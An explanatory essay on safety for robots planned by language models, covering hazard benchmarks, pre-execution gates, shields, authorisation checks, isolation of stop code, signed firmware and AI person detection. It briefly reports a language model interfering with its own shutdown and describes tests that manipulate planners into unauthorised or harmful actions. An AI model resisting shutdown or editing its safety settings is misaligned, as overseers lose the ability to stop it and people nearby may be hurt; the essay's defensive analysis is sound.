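Suppose someone asks a robot to warm up some soup, which is in a glass jar with the lid screwed on. The planner requests four actions, shown here with invented limits:

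| Action | Requested | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| `pick_up(jar)` | grip of 15 newtons | 40 newtons |
| `place_in(jar, microwave)` | 0.2 m/s, 0.8 m from the nearest person | 0.5 m/s, at least 0.5 m away |
| `close(microwave)` | push of 10 newtons | 40 newtons |
| `start(microwave)` | 160 seconds | 300 seconds |

Every request passes the schema and range checks, so the robot carries them all out. If an 800-watt microwave puts all its heat into 300 grams of soup, the soup reaches about 120 degrees Celsius in 160 seconds. Steam and trapped air then push on a seven-centimetre-wide lid with about 900 newtons, more than 20 times the force the arm is allowed to use. The jar may burst in the microwave or in the hands of whoever takes it out.

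The same four actions are harmless with the lid off. This is a semantic hazard because the danger depends on what the objects are and how the actions combine, while the speed, force and distance of each movement are acceptable.

Drive firmware cannot detect this hazard from its motor measurements, because a ten-gram lid changes the load on the arm by only a tenth of a newton. A certified arm's physical limits do not prevent it either, because the arm stays within them. An emergency stop comes too late, because the arm has finished moving by the time pressure builds up, and stopping the arm leaves the microwave on.

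Some semantic hazards are harder to find than a closed lid. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that has to bring a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom without knowing what the bottle contains. They also tested tasks that go smoothly but leave a danger for someone else.

### How often planners produce dangerous plans

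*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The planner receives a formal description that includes the child's position, but no rule about knives and children. Leaving the knife on the table and shutting it in a drawer both achieve the goal.

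Each task has a hidden danger rule. For example, if the robot puts a knife on a table near a child, a counter goes up by one. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero. Ordinary software applies the rule, so the same plan always gets the same verdict, which is not guaranteed when a language model is used instead.

Zhang and colleagues gave 23 models 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 percent of the tasks, but produced a dangerous plan for just over 28 percent. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, but 19 percent of its workable plans were still dangerous, compared with 52 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

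Larger models were much better at planning but only slightly better at avoiding danger. Among 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of workable plans by 26.8 percentage points. It raised the share of plans that avoided the danger, whether or not they would have worked, by only 4.5 points. The share of tasks completed safely, *S*, was close to the product of the two:

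S ≈ F × A

where *F* is the share of workable plans and *A* the share that avoid the danger. The share of workable but dangerous plans is then roughly F × (1 − A). If *A* stays at 50 percent while *F* rises from 50 to 100 percent, the safe plans double from 25 to 50 percent of tasks, and so do the dangerous ones.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came close to this pattern. Turning on its reasoning mode raised the share of tasks with safe plans from about 19 to 56 percent, but it also raised the share with dangerous plans from about 33 to 43 percent. A poor planner often does no harm because the robot cannot carry out its plans, and this accidental protection disappears as the planner improves.

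Factors other than size also matter. Three proprietary reasoning models avoided the danger in 71 to 81 percent of tasks, compared with 38 to 57 percent for the open models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, but the companies publish too little about their training methods to confirm it.

Longer action lists can also make a planner less safe. When Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini still found a workable plan nearly every time, but the share of tasks it completed safely fell by 22.9 percentage points. This is another reason to offer a planner only the actions its job requires.

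These rates do not predict how often a robot would be dangerous in a home. A panel of seven models had found all 1,044 tasks difficult, so the rates are higher than they would be for typical tasks. A language model wrote the tasks, though people reviewed them and rejected about a third. On the other hand, every planner received a complete and correct description of the scene, while a real robot must rely on its sensors. Zhang and colleagues accessed the proprietary models in November 2025, and newer planners may do better.

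### Recognising a hazard and planning around it

A model can correctly label an action as dangerous and still include it in a longer plan. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on recognizing dangerous actions and on keeping them out of plans. The hazards depended on the properties of objects, such as a metal spoon in a bowl about to go into a microwave.

Qwen3-32B, an open model, judged 92.6 percent of single actions correctly. When it planned whole household tasks, such as making breakfast, at most 31.3 percent of its plans were both safe and successful. The scenes contained 12 possible hazards on average. The model recognised 91.8 percent of the unsafe single actions. If it handled each of 12 hazards independently at that rate, it would handle all of them only 36 percent of the time.

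Gemini 3 Pro completed 35.8 percent of the tasks safely when its prompt contained only ordinary examples, and 78.2 percent when the prompt contained examples of safe plans, written safety guidelines and an instruction to review its own plan. However, the guidelines summarised the hazards in the test, and a robot's owner cannot summarise hazards nobody has thought of.

Reviewing a plan can also make it less likely to succeed. The review raised the share of GPT-5 mini's plans that were free of hazards from 60.9 to 70 percent, but cut the share that succeeded from 79.8 to 60.9 percent. As a result, the model completed fewer tasks safely with the review than without it.

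Both benchmarks describe the scene in text. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark developed mainly at Google DeepMind that also uses images and video. It measures whether a model recognises physical danger, but does not require the model to plan a household task.

| Part | What the model has to do | Results, about September 2025 |
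|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios based on hospital reports | name the most likely injury | 92.3% correct on average for three large models |
| the same scenarios with a proposed action | judge whether the action makes an injury more or less likely | 74% correct for the top models |
| 287 generated videos | find the last moment when someone could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro missed it by 0.75 seconds on average |
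| 164 generated images with a physical limit | point only to objects the robot can handle within that limit | 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the limit |

In the image test, a model might be given a 20-kilogram lifting limit and have to point to the objects the robot may lift. The best models most often broke rules about the gripper's shape and type. A planner with the right rule can therefore still break it by misjudging an object in the picture.

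GPT-5 was 40 percent less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percent less accurate. Text benchmarks may therefore overestimate how well a robot that plans from its cameras will recognise risks.

### SafeGate: looking for hazards before the robot moves

Obi and colleagues built SafeGate, a separate check between the user's request and the robot. It works in six stages:

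1. A language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the user's circumstances. For each of these, it considers physical harm, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities and dangerous after-effects, which makes 12 combinations.
2. Software matches each hazard to a template that a person wrote in advance.
3. Fixed rules make the decision. They reject the request if it involves a severe hazard that no precaution can prevent. They send it back to the user if critical information is missing or no template fits the hazard. Otherwise, they approve it.
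4. For an approved request, software combines the precautions from the templates into a contract.
5. Software works through the plan step by step without moving the robot, and uses Z3, a solver for logical constraints, to check each step against the contract.
6. While the robot works, a monitor checks the contract before and after each action. If the robot breaks it, the monitor halts the task, and the planner cannot override the halt.

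For the soup, a contract might forbid running the microwave with a closed container inside. The solver would find that the plan breaks this rule at `start(microwave)`. The plan passes if the planner adds `open(jar)` at the beginning. If the planner cannot repair the plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate refuses the request.

The third stage always gives the same decision for the same list of hazards, but a language model writes that list. If the model omits the lid from the list, the fixed rules won't account for it.

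Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 requests: 100 unsafe, 83 safe and 47 ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two language models and with two other systems, RoboGuard and SELP, which check plans against written constraints.

| System | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with a safety prompt | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a safety prompt | 12.0% | 0% |
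| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |

SafeGate blocks fewer harmless requests than the language models alone. GPT-4o also stopped every unsafe request, but it asked for clarification on almost half of the safe ones. SafeGate handles ambiguous requests less well. It asked the user about only 28.3 percent of them, while GPT-4o asked about 91.3 percent, and Obi and colleagues say this needs more work.

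With no errors in 100 unsafe requests, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Obi and colleagues also wrote the benchmark and ran the competing systems. The 230 requests do not test the contracts or the solver. The evidence for those parts is a description of trials on a real robot, without success rates.

SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, while RoboGuard approved 28 of them. The test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have done as well as SafeGate.

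### RoboGuard: rules tied to a map

RoboGuard did much better in its developers' own tests. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues designed it for a wheeled robot that explores and inspects buildings (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). They gave it three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and stay away from hazardous areas.

A rule such as "do not harm anyone" is too vague for software to check. RoboGuard therefore uses a second language model, separate from the planner, that receives the rules and a map of the scene. It does not receive the user's request, so the wording of the request cannot influence it. If the map contains a person and a doorway, the model might write these constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time:

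- always: do not go to `person_1`;
- always: after going to `doorway_1`, leave it again.

Conventional software then compares the plan with the constraints and replaces it if it violates any of them. This check is exact, so a dangerous plan can get through only if the constraints or the map are wrong. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the second model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the constraints, the share of unsafe plans that got through rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent.

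People can manipulate a planner into requesting harmful actions. In tests of such manipulation, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent, without blocking any of the safe tasks.

The 39 percent in SafeGate's benchmark does not contradict this result, because the two sets of tests used different requests. RoboGuard's own tests covered seven kinds of harmful behavior by a robot that drives around and looks at things. A household robot also heats, pours and cuts, so it needs other rules.

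It also needs a more detailed map. RoboGuard's map lists each object's name and position and shows which places connect. It could contain `jar_1` and `microwave_1`, but not whether the jar is closed. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard depends on an accurate, up-to-date map. In one demonstration, RoboGuard had no constraint about a person until the robot detected the person and added them to the map.

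### A shield that corrects actions

A check can also change an unsafe action into a safe one. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez) does this for a simulated four-legged robot. A language model translates an instruction such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a short code with fields for gait, speed, turning, crouching and jumping. A second code describes the terrain, the slope, nearby obstacles and the battery level.

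Engineers write the safety requirements in temporal logic. For example, the speed level must never exceed 3 on slippery ground, and after a disturbance the robot must eventually return to a walk. A program then builds the shield before the robot starts. It treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings may make any permitted change and the shield must always have an acceptable response. If this is impossible, the program cannot build a shield for those requirements.

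At each step, the shield passes an action unchanged if it is acceptable and corrects any that isn't. If the planner requests speed 5 on slippery ground, the shield might reduce it to 3. The shield also keeps a record of earlier steps because some requirements extend over time.

Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 simulated scenarios of 1,000 steps each. Without the shield, the system broke the safety requirements 495 times when a person gave the instructions and 560 times when a language model was the planner. With the shield, it broke them zero times in both cases. The shield's design guarantees this for the written requirements, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The test did not cover sensor errors or real ground.

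The shield also slowed the robot, reducing its average speed level from about 11 to 7 in a separate test with vague or nonsensical instructions. When the planner received an explanation of each correction, it repeated unsafe proposals 59 percent less often but did not stop making them.

Corrections of this kind work well for numerical settings such as walking speed, because a robot that walks more slowly is still doing much the same task. Heating a sealed jar more gently, however, may only delay the burst. The shield would have to keep the microwave off or change the plan so that the robot opens the jar first, and it could do that only if its codes included a field for the lid.

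### Safe but not permitted

A robot can move safely while carrying out a task that nobody authorised. Suppose a resident asks a robot to take a parcel to the study, but the planner sends the robot to a lodger's bedroom. The robot can drive there slowly and avoid every obstacle, so a check for safe movement would not stop it.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) adds a separate authorisation check. Software turns the user's request into a structured mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places, numerical limits and time period. The user confirms the mission, and the software adds a digital signature that reveals any later change.

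The planner may propose any action, but the robot carries it out only if it passes two independent checks. One compares the action with the signed mission, and the other determines whether it is physically safe. The system also records where each piece of information came from. A camera may show that the study door is closed, but neither the camera nor the planner can change the destination. The user has to sign a new mission to do that.

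Chepuri and Srivastava tested the system with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B as planners. In 240 trials designed to divert them from their missions, the planners proposed an unauthorised action 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. It also blocked 11 hand-written cases and accepted seven legitimate actions.

These samples are small. If the 109 actions were a random sample of what planners propose, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With only seven legitimate actions, the rate of wrongful rejections could be as high as 35 percent. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary and have not yet run the system in a robot simulator.

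Delivery missions are easier to specify than housework missions. "Take parcel 12 to the study" names one object and one place, but "Tidy the kitchen" could involve every object in the room, and a mission that covered them all would rule out very little. The authorisation check also cannot determine whether a mission is sensible. If the user signs a request to heat the sealed jar, only the safety check can stop it.

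### What a proof about a plan covers

Engineers can use a formal check to prove that a plan never breaks a written rule, whichever planner produced it. In the soup example, they could prove that no container on the robot's list of closed containers is ever inside a running microwave.

The proof cannot show that the list of rules is complete. An egg in its shell can also burst in a microwave, but it is not a container, so the rule about closed containers does not cover it. Engineers can add a rule for eggs once somebody thinks of them. SafeGate's templates and a shield's constraints also come from hazards that people have already recognised.

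The proof also depends on the robot's description of the scene. The solver approves the plan if clear film covers a bowl that the robot records as open, or if a jar's lid sticks and `open(jar)` wrongly reports success.

An invented example shows how much recognition matters. Suppose a robot heats food three times a day, one container in ten is closed, and the robot mistakes 2 percent of closed containers for open ones. It would then heat about two closed containers a year, or one every 4,000 hours. Not all of them would burst, but the error rate is about 250 times the highest dangerous-failure rate allowed for PL d.

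Designers can reduce this dependence on recognition by narrowing the actions. They could replace `start(microwave)` with `heat(bowl)`, which works only with two marked bowls that have no lids. The robot then has to recognise a mark, which is easier than judging whether any given container is closed. It could still put an egg in the bowl, so the action would also need a list of approved foods.

The robot can also load the microwave and leave a person to check the contents and press the button. This protects against hazards that nobody wrote down, provided the person looks. If the robot asks too often, as GPT-4o did with almost half of the safe requests in SafeGate's benchmark, people may start to approve everything without checking.

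## Small robots: planner and safety code on one computer

A household robot may run its safety checks on the same small computer as its planner. A second computer would add cost and weight and drain the battery faster. Running the planner onboard also means the robot doesn't need an internet connection. But the planner, the motion software and the code that stops the wheels share one processor, so a fault in the planner can keep the robot from stopping even if the stop code is correct.

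### What the programs share

A hypothetical delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second. A short program reads its laser scanner 20 times a second and brakes when something is within 60 centimetres. The planner, a small language model, runs on the same board.

| Shared resource | Fault in the planner | Effect on the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | the model fills nearly all of it | the operating system ends another program to free some, possibly the stop program |
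| Processor time | the model occupies every core | the stop program runs late |
| Power | heavy computation pulls down the supply voltage | the board restarts, and no program runs in the meantime |
| Write permission | the planner changes a settings file | the robot now brakes at 6 centimetres |

If the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 25 centimetres to stop. It can also travel 5 centimetres between scanner readings, which leaves 30 centimetres, or 0.3 seconds, to spare. If the model delays the stop program by half a second, the robot hits the obstacle at almost 0.9 metres per second.

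Write permission is a separate problem, because the planner can use it even when every program is running normally. Experimenters have reported that a language model able to edit its robot's code sometimes interfered with its own shutdown.

A verified monitor does not solve these problems if it runs on the same board. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, point out that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in its main controller. If an operating system fault crashes the monitor, the machine is unprotected, even if the monitor's code was verified.

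### A safety system on two small boards

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that stops a robot when a person comes too close (*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*). It runs on two low-cost boards, each with a Rockchip RK3588, a chip with an eight-core processor and a neural network accelerator.

The language model works only at the design stage. Huang and colleagues have it interpret ISO 13849-1, the standard behind performance levels, in the role of a senior safety expert. It identifies the quantities that matter, such as the highest speed at which person and robot approach each other (*v_max*), the delay before the stop signal (*T_stop*) and the robot's braking distance (*d_brake*). Software then builds a rule for the distance *d* between them:

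d ≥ v_max · T_stop + 1.5 · d_brake

Engineers have to verify the rule before using it. Someone has to measure the particular robot's braking distance, because a general standard cannot contain it. The rule also makes no separate allowance for how far the person walks while the robot brakes. For the industrial arm that stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres, the rule gives about 37 centimetres with the longest delay that Huang and colleagues measured. With the same delay, the separation formula from ISO/TS 15066 gives 78 centimetres, even before any allowance for measurement errors.

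No language model is involved while the robot works. Each board takes a camera image, and a small neural network finds the people in it. Ordinary code converts their positions into distances and determines whether the robot should continue, slow down or make a category 1 stop. The board processes only the newest image and discards older ones still waiting. If a calculation takes too long or the supply voltage becomes unstable, the board triggers an emergency stop.

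The two boards form a two-channel design. Each has its own memory, storage, power supply and watchdog. Each analyses the images without waiting for the other. They exchange heartbeat signals over a serial connection. Each board also measures voltages on the other, which can reveal a hardware fault that the other board's software misses.

Huang and colleagues timed 10,000 cycles with one visible worker, a partly hidden worker and several workers. The average delay from image to decision was 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene. The longest delay they observed was 58 milliseconds, which they call the worst case, although longer delays could have been missed. At these speeds, 10,000 cycles take about six minutes, so a delay that occurs once an hour would have only about a one in ten chance of appearing. The figures also exclude the time the robot's own controller needs to react to the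 signal.

They then introduced four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat lost | 0.05 s | 39.6 s |
| Neural-network accelerator hangs | 0.002 s | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 0.04 s | 39.5 s |
| Sensor fails | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

The two longest recoveries involve restarting a board. The other board keeps monitoring during those 40 seconds, but a second fault in that time could leave people unprotected. Huang and colleagues chose the two-second wait for a failed sensor to avoid reacting to brief disturbances. A person can walk 3.2 metres in two seconds, so the other board needs a camera that still works. Because the boards are built alike, a design error that makes one fail to detect a person would probably affect both.

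The paper describes a practical path towards PL d and explicitly does not claim full certification, despite the term "ISO-compliant" in its title. Two channels and quick fault detection are part of what PL d requires, but an assessor would also need evidence that one cause cannot disable both boards, records of how the software was developed, and a dangerous-failure rate, which Huang and colleagues do not report.

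The hardware also limits what the system can check for. Two other checks, for unusual objects and unusual human behavior, ran on a separate workstation. Their average scores were 0.68 and 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5.

### Ways to protect the stop

Process isolation is the cheapest remedy because it needs no new parts. On the delivery robot, the developer can run the planner under a user account that cannot change the stop program's files, limit the planner's memory and reserve a processor core for the stop program. This leaves the planner less computing power. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) switched off one core of a four-core processor because it shared a cache with the core running the control code and could disturb its timing. Isolation fails if the operating system crashes or the board loses power.

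A watchdog timer, which takes a set action unless a program resets it in time, covers some of those cases. In Abdi and colleagues' design, each critical program records when it finished its last task, and a monitoring program resets the timer only if the task it is checking finished on schedule. If the operating system hangs, the monitoring program can't run, so the timer expires and the computer reloads all its software from read-only memory.

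This works only if the computer restarts before the machine needs its next critical command. At 1 metre per second, the delivery robot could drive 40 metres while one of Huang and colleagues' boards restarted. Its watchdog should therefore stop the motors first, and the motor drive is a good place for it. If the drive brakes after 0.1 seconds without a message, the robot travels 10 centimetres before it starts to slow down.

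The stop program should send that message, and only after it has checked a new scanner reading. If the motion software sends it, the wheels keep turning after the stop program has crashed, because the watchdog still receives messages. Even when the stop program sends it, the watchdog can detect that the program has stopped sending messages, but not that it is sending wrong answers on schedule.

Mohan and colleagues made their timing check much stricter. A separate chip measured how long the control code took on each run and treated an unusually short or long run as a sign of intrusion. The normal range was only about 0.6 microseconds wide. A range that narrow suits short control code, which takes nearly the same time on every run, but a language model's response time varies far too much for it.

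In the next step up, only a separate microcontroller, a small single-chip computer, can enable the motors. The main computer can request a speed, but the wheels turn only while the microcontroller keeps the motors enabled. The chip maker NXP calls this a "checker-doer" pattern.

*The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) describes an early version, System-Level Simplex, designed to withstand faults in the operating system and the main processor. Earlier Simplex designs ran the controller, monitor and backup as programs on one computer. System-Level Simplex moved the monitor and backup to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. Bak and colleagues applied it to a pacemaker and an inverted pendulum. The design withstood faults they deliberately introduced into the pendulum's control software and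 operating system.

Mohan and colleagues' pendulum shows how to wire such a system. The main computer writes its motor command into the FPGA's memory. The FPGA checks that command and its backup controller's command against the pendulum's state, then sends one of them to the motor. The sensors also connect to the FPGA, so the researchers had to modify the commercial pendulum. A small robot needs the same arrangement, because if its microcontroller gets the scanner readings from the main computer, a crash of that computer cuts them off.

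Some robots need the second chip to do more than stop the motors. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes a prototype in which one unit takes over a basic version of the other's work after a failure. The prototype detects the failure, starts the fallback and restores the saved state within five milliseconds. This is much faster than restarting a whole board, partly because the saved state is only 256 bits.

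Manufacturers can also put AI and safety hardware in one product. NVIDIA describes IGX Thor, the computer in Digit 5, as an AI module with built-in functional safety hardware. The planner and safety code may therefore run on separate processors within one module, but an assessor still has to check what else they share, such as a power supply.

A hard-wired stop uses no software. A button or pressure-sensitive bumper opens the circuit that powers or enables the motors. Agilent's *Direct Drive Robot User Guide* describes a laboratory robot with a red button that cuts its power. On a small robot, the switches, relays and wiring add bulk and weight. The stop also works only when somebody presses the button or the robot touches something, so it works best alongside a microcontroller that monitors the scanner. It suits only robots that can safely lose power.

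### Who may change the safety code

A separate microcontroller gives little protection if the planner can install new software on it. Signed firmware prevents this. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key that it keeps away from the robot. Before the microcontroller runs a new version, it checks the digital signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed even one instruction, the check fails and the microcontroller rejects the update.

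A signature shows who released the firmware and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is correct. An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the microcontroller should also reject versions older than the one installed. Settings need separate protection because the firmware's signature may not cover values stored in another file, such as a stopping distance. A checksum reveals a changed setting only if someone compares it with a record the planner cannot edit, since a program that can change the setting may also be able to calculate a new checksum.

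Access control determines who can make changes. The delivery robot could refuse new safety settings unless a technician is holding down a switch inside its case. Mohan and colleagues assume that trusted engineers carry out all updates in person. That is reasonable for a power plant, but sending engineers to a thousand delivery robots would be expensive. Remote updates are practical for such a fleet, provided the secret key stays secure.

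Stuxnet, a malicious program that altered industrial controllers, is an example of what can go wrong. It changed the frequency supplied to motors from a normal range of 807 to 1,210 hertz to 1,410 hertz and then to 2 hertz, and it hid the changes from the operators. A robot's owner therefore shouldn't rely only on the main computer's report that the safety settings are unchanged.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-1:2025 requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats, and they may need measures such as secure communication interfaces, user authentication and encrypted protocols. After the assessment, a manufacturer might choose to sign its firmware. The handbook must describe the functions that prevent unauthorised access and tell users which organisational measures they need. Safety-related communication also needs protection against messages that are corrupted, delayed or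 from a disguised sender. On a small robot, protection against disguised senders could keep the planner from imitating the stop program's heartbeat.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", so it may not cover the theft of camera images if the robot's movements are unaffected. A threat assessment that considers only outside attackers would miss a planner that already has an account on the robot. The manufacturer should treat that account as a possible source of unauthorised changes, even if nobody has tampered with the planner.

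### Robots without certified safety firmware

Many inexpensive robots have no certified safety firmware. The standard for industrial robots doesn't apply to household products, and makers of research robots often leave safety to users.

Hello Robot makes Stretch, a robot with an arm on a wheeled base. The company's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* says the robot is for research in controlled indoor environments and lacks the certifications required for other uses, such as in consumers' homes. Stretch robots have a "runstop" button on the head that pauses the base, lift and arm. Hello Robot's *Safety Guide* warns that this button is not equivalent to the emergency stop on industrial equipment and that the company makes no safety guarantees about it. According to the company's *Tutorial*, users can also switch off several built-in safety functions through the robot's parameters.

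These choices suit researchers, who need to change how the robot works and can keep a hand near the button. They are much less suitable for a robot whose planner can write files, because the planner might be able to change the same parameters.

The maker of a mobile base may leave even more to the integrator. AgileX Robotics' *Safety Information* for its Scout base says the product does not come with complete functions for avoiding collisions and falls or warning when a living thing approaches. The integrator has to assess the complete robot and connect any safety equipment it needs. Adding a language model and an ordinary obstacle-avoidance program to such a base does not give it a safety-rated stop, though the robot may drive well in a demonstration.

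## Detecting people with AI: when the model becomes part of the safety function

A separate microcontroller can stop a robot even after the planner has crashed, but only if a sensor detects something to stop for. A robot in a cluttered place has to recognise people, and neural networks are much better at that than simple sensors. Engineers who have kept AI away from the motors may therefore still need it inside a safety function.

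### Where simple sensors work

In some workplaces, the safety system doesn't need to recognise people. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a Unitree G1 that carries small cubes between two stations in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain (a row of light beams) guards the open side. Anything that breaks a beam triggers the stop. The curtain cannot tell a person from a trolley, but it doesn't have to, because nothing should cross the beams while the robot works.

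Digit 5 is meant to walk among shelves, carts and people on an open floor, where a sensor that reacted to every nearby object would stop it constantly. NVIDIA describes a similar problem with driverless forklifts inside trailers, where onboard sensors misclassify the cargo and walls as obstacles and the forklifts slow down sharply or stop. To keep working in such places, a machine must distinguish people from pallets, and fixed rules are bad at recognizing people who crouch, carry boxes or stand half hidden behind a shelf.

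### Three ways to stop for a person

Gemini Robotics ER 2 can halt a humanoid when someone is nearby. According to Hansen and Xu, the robot resumes work only once the area is clear. Parada explains that the model triggers "safety tool calls", so the stop is an ordinary function call. The model must recognise the person in the video and request the stop, and then the developer's program must carry it out.

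Detecting people with an AI model takes time. Google's example program asks the model about the scene once a second, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 metres between two questions. The answer also has to travel over the internet. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark of language models that direct humanoids, allows half a second for this when it tests whether the robot stops after losing its camera. A fixed monitor would stop the robot at once. If the two delays raised the industrial arm's reaction time from 0.1 to 1.5 seconds, its separation distance would grow from 1.09 to 4.73 metres.

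The same benchmark forbids all movement while a person is within half a metre. A person walking towards the robot covers that distance in 0.31 seconds, so an answer that takes half a second arrives after they have reached it.

Google's evidence for the feature is benchmark scores. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at detecting people nearby, but a ranking does not show how often the model would miss someone in real use. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that current benchmarks of timely safety responses use simulations or recorded videos, and that none measures the whole delay on a real robot.

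Parada calls a stop of this kind a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. Those standards also require a stated reliability and a worst-case reaction time, and neither launch announcement gives these figures for ER 2. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* is more cautious, calling a similar feature in the older Gemini Robotics 1.5 "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". ER 2's terms of use forbid safety-critical applications. The feature may still prevent accidents as an extra layer of protection, as long as the builder does not rely on it.

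Agility is developing its own person detection for Digit and plans to run it on Halos, NVIDIA's safety platform for robots. The platform's computer, IGX Thor, has a small safety processor with its own power, clocks and connections. Its operating system, Halos Core, can run safety programs and AI programs in separate virtual machines. If this separation works as described, a planner that fills the main memory should not be able to block the code that stops the robot.

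The detection system is a separate matter from the platform, and the platform's own status is easy to misread:

- NVIDIA describes the safety processor as "SIL 3 capable". This means that it suits a safety function at that level, provided the rest of the design also qualifies.
- NVIDIA describes Halos Core as certified to automotive safety standards, which are not the standards for robots.
- In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland was inspecting the computer and the operating system for "certification readiness", according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Full-stack safety system for physical AI* (2026).
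- NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls the hardware "certifiable" in one place and "certified" in another. It refers readers to the assessment documents for the exact configuration and scope, which is good advice.

Even a complete certificate for the platform would be evidence only that the computer runs Agility's network correctly. If the network does not recognise someone kneeling behind a cart, its output will be wrong even though the computer ran it correctly, and that output will not cause the safety processor to stop the robot.

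Agility therefore needs to get the detection itself assessed. Once NVIDIA's inspection lab has checked Digit, Agility can take the lab's certificate to a body such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions for final certification. The lab is accredited for this work, but it belongs to NVIDIA and inspects products built on NVIDIA's platform, so the outside body's decision is more valuable evidence.

Mantis Robotics' press release *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announces that the Finnish branch of the testing company SGS has certified all of the arm's safety features to PL d. One of them senses the distance to moving objects nearby and adjusts the arm's speed. The MR-1 reaches 90 centimetres, carries 5 kilograms and moves at up to 10 metres per second.

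The release promotes the arm as "Physical AI" but does not mention whether the sensing uses a learned model, so it does not show that an assessor has accepted a neural network for detecting people at PL d. Measuring the distance to an object does not require recognising it, and assessors know how to evaluate distance sensors. The release also omits the sensor's range and response time. Both matter at such speeds because an arm that takes 0.1 seconds to react moves a metre in that time at full speed, which is more than its own reach, so it can use that speed only while the space around it is empty.

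| | ER 2 on a humanoid | Digit 5 on Halos | Mantis MR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it detects people | a general AI model interprets video | Agility's own detection system | distance sensing |
| What triggers the stop | a function call by the model | a separate safety controller | the arm's certified safety system |
| Outside assessment of the detection | none announced | planned | PL d, according to the company |
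| What the buyer still needs to know | how often and how late it misses people | the result and scope of the certification | range, response time and what the sensor can miss |

### Counting the people a detector misses

Suppose people approach a warehouse robot 40 times a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 10,000 approaches. If its detector misses one approach in a thousand, the robot will fail to react to someone ten times a year. Most of these misses will cause no harm, because the robot is usually not moving towards the person at that moment.

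Ten misses are still far too many for a safety function. If the robot works 16 hours a day, it misses someone once every 400 hours, 2,500 times as often as PL d allows. To meet that limit of one miss per million hours, the detector could miss only one approach in 2.5 million. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 7.5 million test approaches without a miss. Collecting them would take one robot 750 years, or a thousand robots nine months.

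A hardware failure rate does not include these misses, because no component has broken. Scores for single images can also make a detector look better than it is, because consecutive images are nearly identical and errors in them are not independent. If the network fails to recognise a person bending over a box, it will probably keep failing until that person stands up. A network that misses a person in one image out of ten will therefore probably miss the same person ten times in a row far more often than once in ten billion cases, which would be the rate if errors were independent. Developers therefore have to count how often the detector misses a person approaching the robot, including when it detects them too late for the robot to stop.

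A second sensor that also misses one approach in a thousand helps greatly, unless both sensors fail from the same cause, as two safety channels can. A stack of boxes can hide a person from a camera and a laser scanner mounted side by side. If *N* is the number of approaches per year, *p₁* and *p₂* are the two miss rates and *c* is the share of the first sensor's misses that have a cause in common with the second, then

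missed approaches per year = N · p₁ · (c + (1 − c) · p₂)

For the warehouse robot, this gives:

| Sensors | Missed approaches per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10 | 5 weeks |
| Two, fully independent | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Two, 1% of misses shared | 0.11 | 9 years |
| Two, 5% of misses shared | 0.51 | 2 years |
| Two, 20% of misses shared | 2.0 | 6 months |

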